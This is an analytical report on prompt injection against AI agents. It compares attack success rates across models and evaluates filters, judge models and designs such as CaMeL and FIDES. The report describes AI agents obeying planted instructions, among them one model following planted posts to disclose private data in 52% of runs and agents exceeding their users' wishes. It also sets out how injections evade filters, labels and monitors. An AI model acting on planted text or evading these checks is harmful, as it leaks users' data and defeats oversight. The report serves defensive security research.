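OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed only 0.05% of the time. That figure is not much use for judging agents, because someone other than the user normally writes the injection, and the user is its victim.

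OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the more useful figures, which cover attacks planted in third-party content. The previous model resisted 96.23% of individual attempts. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after further training of the same kind, resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also retired two older prompt injection tests because they had become too easy for recent models.

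### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has produced the best public comparison of different developers' models. It began with a three-week public competition for $40,000 in prizes, described by Dziemian and colleagues. The 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 where the agent used tools such as a shop or a bank, 15 where it wrote code, and 8 where it operated a computer through screenshots. The organisers hid the models' names.

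In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of this. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the message. Participants had the advantage of seeing the conversation before the injection and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn to mislead the agent, so the competition did not test attacks that develop over a longer conversation.

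Out of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The results are good evidence that training matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, both score about 85% on a well-known test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between general ability and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a link, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how it was trained matter more than its general ability. Developers therefore shouldn't expect the problem to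 disappear as models become more capable.

But no model's training stopped attacks from succeeding. Even against the strongest models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Attacks that beat a strong model also tended to beat weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the collected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

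### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan regularly holds competitions and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many different models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts at a scenario.

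| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The table describes the models of early autumn. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer model, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

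Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 4.8% are nearly, but not exactly, a like-for-like comparison. Both give the chance of a success within 15 attempts, and both use attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in the first half of 2026. However, OpenAI counts 1,810 attacks, six more than Anthropic. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection, while OpenAI describes the version of Astra in the test as "safeguards-enabled". The results support ranking Opus 5 ahead of Astra on this benchmark, but the exact size of the gap means little. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the original competition was a much worse result than Astra's, because it was the rate for a single attempt.)

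Fable 5.1's score rests on only five successful attacks in the 7,124 tests Gray Swan ran. In 23% of the tests, Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity or biology passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference here, as one of the five attacks succeeded through the older model and four through Fable 5.1 itself. The remaining weakness is mainly in agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

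### Who runs the tests

Developers run or commission most of these tests, and they have an interest in good results. Even the Gray Swan competition is only partly independent, because AI developers helped to sponsor it and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan also gives each partner company the successful attacks on its own models, which the company can use to harden its next model. That model may then do better on the benchmark than against new kinds of attack.

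There are some safeguards against flattering results. Outsiders wrote the attacks and could win money if the attacks worked. The UK and US government institutes for AI security and standards took part and received the full data. OpenAI also published a score for Astra that was worse than its main rival's, and a score for Sol that was much worse.

The measured improvement can still depend on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, failures fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, but about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan's benchmark allows 15 attempts, which narrows the gap between a weak model and a strong one. But if OpenAI's rates applied independently to 15 attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack would still have fallen about fourteenfold, from about 44% to 3%. A likely explanation is that Astra learned more about resisting GPT-Red,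 the attacker it trained against, than about resisting people. Gray Swan's figure is the better guide to how much safer the model has become.

Companies also choose which results to put first. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outside researchers say that these models and their safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and object that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In its own summary, Anthropic called Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier models and noted that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both accounts can be correct, because a model can set a record on one test while getting worse on another. A buyer who reads only the summary would learn about the record but could miss the decline that the researchers describe.

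### What a low rate leaves open

A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and a better attacker may succeed more often. Human red-teamers broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red broke it in 84%. Similarly, Fable 5.1 had far higher attack success rates in a coding test whose attacker was trained on the test's own scenarios than it did against Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks.

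Small changes in the situation matter too. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board, where planted posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on 3.77% of indirect injections, followed the posts in 52% of runs, while Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, and it classes the result as a problem of communication between agents, not as prompt injection. But a user whose data leaked would suffer the same harm under either classification.

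Training a model to ignore planted instructions protects a product only while the product is using that model. In a browser test that Anthropic ran without its extra safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in sessions that had switched to an older model.

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task did not need a login. Zenity successfully attacked Atlas and other browsers in August 2026. OpenAI aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, and the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% within two months of GPT-Red's publication suggests that training can do this quickly.

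That is a strong reason to use a well-trained model in any agent, though it does little to justify giving the agent access to something whose loss would seriously harm its user. Dziemian and colleagues, some of whom work for the companies that do this training, reach a similar view. They call for designing the whole system to limit what an agent can do and to keep untrusted text from steering it.

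## The case for filters around the model

A company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't train it to resist new attacks, but it can add a filter, a separate check on what enters or leaves the model. Vendors sell filters under names such as guardrail, AI firewall and prompt shield. One filter can protect several models, and the company can keep it when it changes model supplier.

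Filters are also quicker to change than models. A security team might have a rule against a new attack the day it appears, whereas retraining takes longer and could make the model worse at something else. Because a filter makes a separate decision about each item, it can also log what it stopped. Nguyen and colleagues found that models hardly ever refuse openly, so a model that resists an attack often leaves no such record.

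Anthropic has published good evidence that safeguards outside the model can work with different models and can be improved without changing those models. It tested four models in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model alone, with Anthropic's original safeguards, and with an improved set.

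| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

On every model, the improved safeguards let through about a fifth as many attacks as the original ones did. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four, was safer with the improved safeguards than Opus 4.5 was without any safeguards. But the original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, so a buyer learns very little from the fact that a product has a filter.

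### Where filters sit

In the inbox example, a stranger's email tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. A filter on the user's prompt would miss this attack, because the user only asked for a summary. Such filters mainly stop direct injection and jailbreaks.

A filter on fetched content checks the email before the model reads it. This is the earliest chance to stop the attack, but the filter has to recognise the attack from the email's wording. Microsoft's filter failed to do this with EchoLeak.

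A filter on tool calls runs only when the agent tries to forward the messages. By then the attacker may already be steering the model, but the filter has a concrete action to assess. It can check whether a user who wanted a summary would also want a month of mail sent to an unknown address.

The last place to put a filter is on the output, before the user sees it. The filter can remove a link or an image that would carry stolen data to the attacker. It can't help if the agent has already sent the data by email.

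The filter's response matters as well as its position. When a filter flags something, it can block the whole request, cut out the suspicious part, ask the user what to do, or pass the content on with a warning. Blocking gives the most protection against a real attack but does the most damage when the alarm is false.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters follow written rules. A rule might reject any text that contains a known attack phrase, but an attacker can get round it by rewording. A rule that removes every image hosted on an outside website is much harder to evade because it applies whatever the attacker writes.

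A small classifier learns from examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each new piece of text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter acts. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Classifiers need little enough computing power to run on everything an agent reads, and they can catch reworded attacks that no rule covers.

Filters do less well on attacks unlike the examples they were trained on. Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers designed for chatbot safety on attacks planted in an agent's working environment. About 44% of attacks still succeeded in a subset of cases chosen because attacks on them usually worked. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt, which take almost no effort to add, cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models became less useful.

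A developer can use a second language model to judge whether fetched content or the agent's proposed action fits the user's request. Such a judge can take context into account, which a small classifier usually can't. For example, sending an invoice to an accountant is fine if the user asked for it, but suspicious if the instruction came from an email. But a judge is slower and more expensive than a classifier, and any attacker's text it reads may fool it too.

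In AI research, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. As the model processes an email, it computes a long series of numbers, and a probe can learn the pattern that appears when the model is treating the email as a command. Ye and colleagues used probes to study how models identify the source of a text. Probes need little extra computation because the model already produces these numbers. However, they lack one of the main advantages of filters, since each probe works with only one model and an outside vendor can't see inside a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

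### Filters to buy or download

Microsoft (Prompt Shields), Google (Model Armor), Amazon (Bedrock Guardrails) and Cisco (AI Defense) have all sold filters to companies that build their own AI products. The security company Lakera has offered a rival, Lakera Guard. When Microsoft introduced Prompt Shields in 2024, it had one check for the user's prompt and another for documents. It reported whether it had found an attack, and customers could program their own software to respond.

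Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor were built mainly to check prompts and responses. That suits a chatbot, where an attack usually arrives in the prompt and any harm appears in the answer. An attack on an agent may arrive in an email and do its damage through a tool call, so the customer has to make sure that emails and tool calls also pass through the filter.

Free, open-source filters are also available. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, combines several checks around an agent. A small classifier looks for injected text, a second language model checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal, and a scanner looks for security flaws in any code the agent writes. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers set up their own checks, including on prompts, retrieved documents and output. Anyone can inspect and test open-source filters before relying on them, but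 attackers can also use a copy to practise evading them.

### How Google combines filters in Workspace

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar in Google Workspace. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five protections around Gemini, in addition to the model's training.

1. Classifiers check the emails and files that Gemini retrieves for malicious instructions. If they flag everything, Gemini gives no answer. If they flag some of it, Gemini answers from the rest.
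2. Google surrounds the content with reminders to do what the user asked and to ignore any instructions in the content. This is an instruction to the model and works only if the model follows it.
3. Software refuses to display images from outside addresses. It also checks links against Google's list of unsafe websites and replaces suspicious ones with a notice.
4. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
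5. When one of these defences stops an attack, the user sees a notification with a link to an explanation.

The image rule is probably the most dependable of the five. Google says it closes the route EchoLeak used, and it can do so even if the classifiers miss the email and the model obeys it. The rule doesn't stop an attack that deletes a file or sends a message, which is one reason for the other layers.

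Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google keeps these defences up to date. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated red teaming, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue, and software then generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on others it has held back. For filters that use a language model, engineers rewrite the model's instructions instead.

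Google can respond to an urgent threat by changing a setting in a central policy system, for example to block a particular text pattern. Gavish says this is faster than updating a trained model, but gives no times. An update within hours is plausible for a written rule, but less so for a classifier that needs new examples, retraining and tests. The vendors' promise of rapid updates is therefore most believable for written rules, which are also the easiest filters to evade by rewording. A rule can still stop copies of an attack while Google trains a model to recognise its variants.

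Google also measures each defence by running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defence switched on and then off. This is a good way to find out what a defence contributes, because an attack that fails might have failed without it. Gavish reports no results from these tests, so outsiders can't tell which of Google's defences contribute most.

### Anthropic's probes and auto mode

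Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Auto mode replaces most requests with two filters, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does.

Anthropic calls the first filter a prompt injection probe. It scans the results of tool calls, including files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools, before the agent reads them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the probe examines the text itself or the internal activity of a model reading it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context window but still passes the content on. A false alarm therefore doesn't block a document the agent needs, but the protection depends on the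 model heeding the warning.

The second filter is a language model that judges the agent's tool calls and can block them. It receives the user's messages and the calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's explanations of its actions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the agent tries to follow it, the filter doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

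This design largely answers the objection that text which fools the agent might also fool the filter. The attacker can still reach the judge indirectly, by getting the agent to make a tool call that looks harmless. The judge also loses some useful information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Not every action goes to the judge. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without it, partly to save time and partly because programmers can review and undo the edits. The judge checks most other actions in two stages:

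- It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
- If the answer is to block, the judge considers the same action again, this time reasoning it through.

Anthropic tested the judge on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The quick check missed 1.8% of them, and the full process missed 5.7%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full process also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

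When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to stop and ask a person, so a hijacked agent can't keep trying variations for ever.

Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat both filters independently. If the probe missed 20% of attacks (an invented figure) and the judge missed 5.7%, about 1.1% would get past both, provided the misses were unrelated. But a planted request that closely resembles the user's own task could escape both filters for the same reason. In the worst case, the probe would miss every attack that the judge misses, and 5.7% would get through.

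A coding test gives some idea of how the probes perform without the judge. The probes reduced the original attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%, but a stronger version of the attacker still succeeded in 12.80%. The improvement was smaller when measured by scenario. The original attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios without the probes and in 18 with them.

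### Auto mode as the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

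Part of the advantage was that the filter did not tire. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, and people might take more care with their own projects. The researchers also inserted the dangerous commands themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how well auto mode stops an attacker who tries to make a command look innocent.

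Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested something closer to that by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic then improved the judge, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks that the judge missed fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. On the secret set, the improved judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could therefore improve a filter against attacks that Anthropic had not seen, without retraining the agent.

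Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is little evidence of the filters' effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without them.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% in Auto-review, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to auto mode. An automatic check seems to have stopped many attacks that the model would have obeyed. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current rate may differ.

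### What zero successes can support

In September, Anthropic reported another attack success rate of zero, from a browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. The test planted attacks in web pages across 110 environments that Anthropic's models had not seen in training. Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, and software checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

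| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Environments, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Auto mode helped, and it also stopped the attacks in sessions that had switched to an older model. This is an advantage over protection that exists only in the newest model.

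Anthropic did not report a result with the probes alone, so the test can't show how much each of the two filters contributed. Because Cowork always runs the probes, none of its users face the 2.64% rate. If the probes already stop most of the attacks, the benefit of turning on auto mode is smaller than the table suggests.

A model may also be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. A common upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is the value at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. This value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and is roughly 3/n for large n. Fable 5.1 faced 1,100 attempts, so the upper bound is about 0.3% per attempt.

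But the attempts were not independent. Without safeguards, 29 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all in just 10 environments. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread across about 26 environments. Ten attempts in one environment therefore provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten environments.

Counting the 110 environments is safer, and gives an upper bound of 3/110, or about 2.7%. The test is therefore compatible with auto mode failing in as many as one in 37 situations like these, given ten attempts at each. Even this bound assumes the environments are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, and Anthropic chose them by hand. It also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who practises against auto mode.

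Opus 5 has not solved browser-based prompt injection by itself. In an earlier test, no attack succeeded against it across 129 browser scenarios, and a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model may have solved the problem. The article adds that this result holds only with auto mode on. When Anthropic removed the safeguards in a later test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven environments.

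Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built a working injection against auto mode. Its success rate was 60% to 80%, but Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this comes from sets of only five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate how often the attack would work, but a single success is enough to show that the zeros do not extend to every attack. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their businesses run on.

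## The case for system designs that make hijacking harmless

Trained models and filters both have to judge whether text is hostile. Either can be wrong, and an attacker can keep trying until it is. Some security engineers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually hijack the model, and design the surrounding software so that a hijacked model can't do serious harm.

Ordinary program code can give this assurance because it doesn't have to recognise the attack. If a model has no tool for sending email, it can't send any, even if an attacker has fooled it completely. Google's rule against loading outside images in Workspace works the same way on a small scale. Detection can't give the same assurance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, call it an arms race in which every new detector prompts attackers to find a new way round it.

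Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives developers the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) reasons similarly, and concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees as long as both agents and their defences depend on present language models. It recommends that developers deliberately limit what agents can do, and accept that some tasks will become harder or impossible.

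### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and never shows the privileged model anything that the quarantined model has read or written. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

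1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

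A hidden instruction to forward a month of messages would reach only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The attacker could still make that model write a false summary, or one that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a category name cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

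He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### CaMeL and the false address

Google DeepMind found a further weakness in the two-model pattern. The privileged model chooses the action, but details such as a recipient's address may come from the quarantined model, and an attacker can change these details. In 2025 DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that tries to fix both weaknesses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

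Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to Bob, whose address is on the project's web page. (DeepMind's own version takes the address from a file of meeting notes.) Before the agent reads anything from outside, CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
page = read_page("project page")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", page)
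budget = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. The page might contain any of three planted lines.

- **An order to forward the user's mail.** This fails. The quarantined model has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding mail. Nothing on the page can add one.
- **An order to attach the payroll file as well.** This fails too, because the program already specifies the attachment.
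- **A false address for Bob.** The quarantined model finds the address, as the program asked, and the interpreter passes it to the email tool. The plan has run correctly, but the budget is about to go to the attacker.

The false address can appear as an ordinary line of contact details, with no instruction for an injection filter to detect.

CaMeL defends against false data with labels, which its designers call capabilities. Each label records where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Anything computed from a value inherits its label, so the address carries the label of the web page. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that inspects the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy might let the agent send the budget only to people on its list of permitted readers. The attacker isn't on the list,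 so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

But a label records only where an address came from, not whether it is correct. If Bob isn't on the list, CaMeL treats his real address the same way as the false one, and a user who had to look the address up may not be able to tell them apart. If the attacker substitutes the address of another colleague who is allowed to read the budget, the policy allows the email and Bob never gets it. CaMeL can prevent an unauthorised disclosure if somebody has written the right policy, but it can't ensure that the information on the web page is correct.

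### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results it receives along the way. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that was based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A single agent running CaMeL has this property.

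The words "given the results" leave an attacker some influence. If the plan is to send the budget to Bob, or to Alice when the page lists Bob as on leave, anyone who can edit the page can choose between Bob and Alice but can't add Carol as a recipient. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and it doesn't break the guarantee.

CaMeL treats the descriptions of the agent's tools as trusted information, so its guarantee doesn't cover an attack like Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, in which a malicious server put its instructions in a tool description.

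The guarantee also fails when one CaMeL agent sends instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator directed one agent that read a database and another that sent notifications. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans, but the orchestrator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, wrote a new plan and emailed the data to the outside address.

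Their repair gives each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planning model can't see. The interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instructions. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the repair. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of these protections. The stronger evidence for the repair is that every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used the gap it closes.

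Garby and colleagues found gaps in the label tracking itself. A program can reveal a secret by not doing something. Suppose a plan starts with a public note saying "rich" and, through an intermediate step, erases the note if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks a value as secret only when a step that depends on the secret changes it. If the balance is high, the note is unchanged and stays public, so a later step can send it out. An attacker who can't write the plan would need CaMeL's planning model to produce code of this shape, so the gap is more a flaw in the guarantee than an easy attack. CaMeL's designers have not proved that its tracking is sound, and they call such formal work a "crucial direction" for the future.

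Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels work correctly. Attacks on an agent they built in the language still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers only the flows of information that the labels are meant to control, and an attack can succeed in some other way.

### Labels on data and rules for actions

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Data usually carries an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it. The table shows one rule for each label. The agent may make a payment only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and it may publish data only if the data is labelled public.

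| What influenced the tool call | Integrity | Confidentiality | Make a payment? | Publish the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Public | Yes | Yes |
| The company's sales database | Trusted | Secret | Yes | No |
| A public web page | Untrusted | Public | No | Yes |
| The web page and the database | Untrusted | Secret | No | No |

When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A confidentiality label can also be a list of readers, and then only people on every list may read the result. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering his email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent can't send that reply to Marco without asking. Nobody has attacked Alex in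 this example, so the rule also catches mistakes the model makes without an attack.

With the most obvious way of using labels, reading a single web page makes an agent's whole context window untrusted, and the agent can no longer take any important action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to avoid this. FIDES hides data behind named variables, as the two-model pattern does, but only when the data would make the context's label stricter. The main model can read everything else directly. It can still pass a hidden email to a tool by name, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing the body of the message to come from an untrusted source.

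Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policies off, and none on FIDES with the policies on. They excluded a few cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding the data stopped most of the attacks, but the model could still read it, and only the policies prevented the model from acting on what it read.

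The confidentiality guarantee in FIDES covers data that the agent copies or sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent books a clinic appointment only when a private test result is positive, anyone who can see the booking learns the result. Costa and colleagues deliberately left such leaks out of the guarantee, because preventing them would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything private.

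### When the next step depends on what a page says

A fixed plan suits a request like the one about Bob's budget, where the user has already decided what should happen. But for a request like "follow the instructions in John's latest email", nobody can write the plan until the agent has read the email.

FIDES can handle some of the cases in between. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The quarantined model reads the emails and can return only yes or no. FIDES shows that result to the main model, which decides whether to continue. If the main model continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

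An attacker can therefore create or hide a meeting and choose its details, but can't turn the task into a bank transfer. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack. But that depends on the question. If the agent asks whether an email authorises a payment, a false "yes" is enough for the attack to succeed.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more freedom. It can read everything and choose its own steps, but the system checks the values the agent puts into tool calls that change something or send data out.

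1. Before anyone uses the agent, its developers list those tools and the sensitive details in each, such as the recipient of a payment. Every such detail has a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and account details, but no outside content, and adjusts the rules. If the user says that an address is in Bob's email, the model adds Bob as an accepted source.
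3. As the agent works, ordinary software records where each piece of content came from. It relies on evidence that the text itself can't fake, such as a sender's verified address.
4. Before a sensitive tool call runs, ordinary software looks for each value in the accepted sources. If it can't find the complete value there, it blocks the call.

ROPE would block both the false address and Bob's real one if they came from the project's web page, since anyone might have written the page. It would accept an address from an email that the mail system had verified as Bob's.

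Ma and colleagues prove that if a sensitive detail has a rule about its source, ROPE blocks any value found only in text that an attacker could have written. They also prove that rewording a planted instruction can't change ROPE's decision about a particular value. Both results assume that the platform accurately records who wrote what. The first also assumes that the user's own records contain no planted values, which ROPE helps ensure, and that the developers' list of sensitive details is complete.

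The proofs don't show that the agent used an accepted value for the right purpose. If a user's records include two suppliers, planted text might still lead the agent to pay the wrong one. No rule restricts the source of some details, such as the wording of an email, so an attacker can influence them freely. Forwarded mail also looks like a problem, because if Bob forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's text arrives under Bob's verified name.

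In a test with a fixed set of 560 attack cases, ROPE kept the attack success rate between 0.2% and 0.3% on four models. Without a defence, 49.6% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, succeeded. All four models are old, but the software check in step 4 doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

### How Chrome separates websites

Google has brought some of these ideas to Chrome, an ordinary web browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two new protections for the browser's Gemini agent, alongside requests for the user's approval and a filter for injected instructions.

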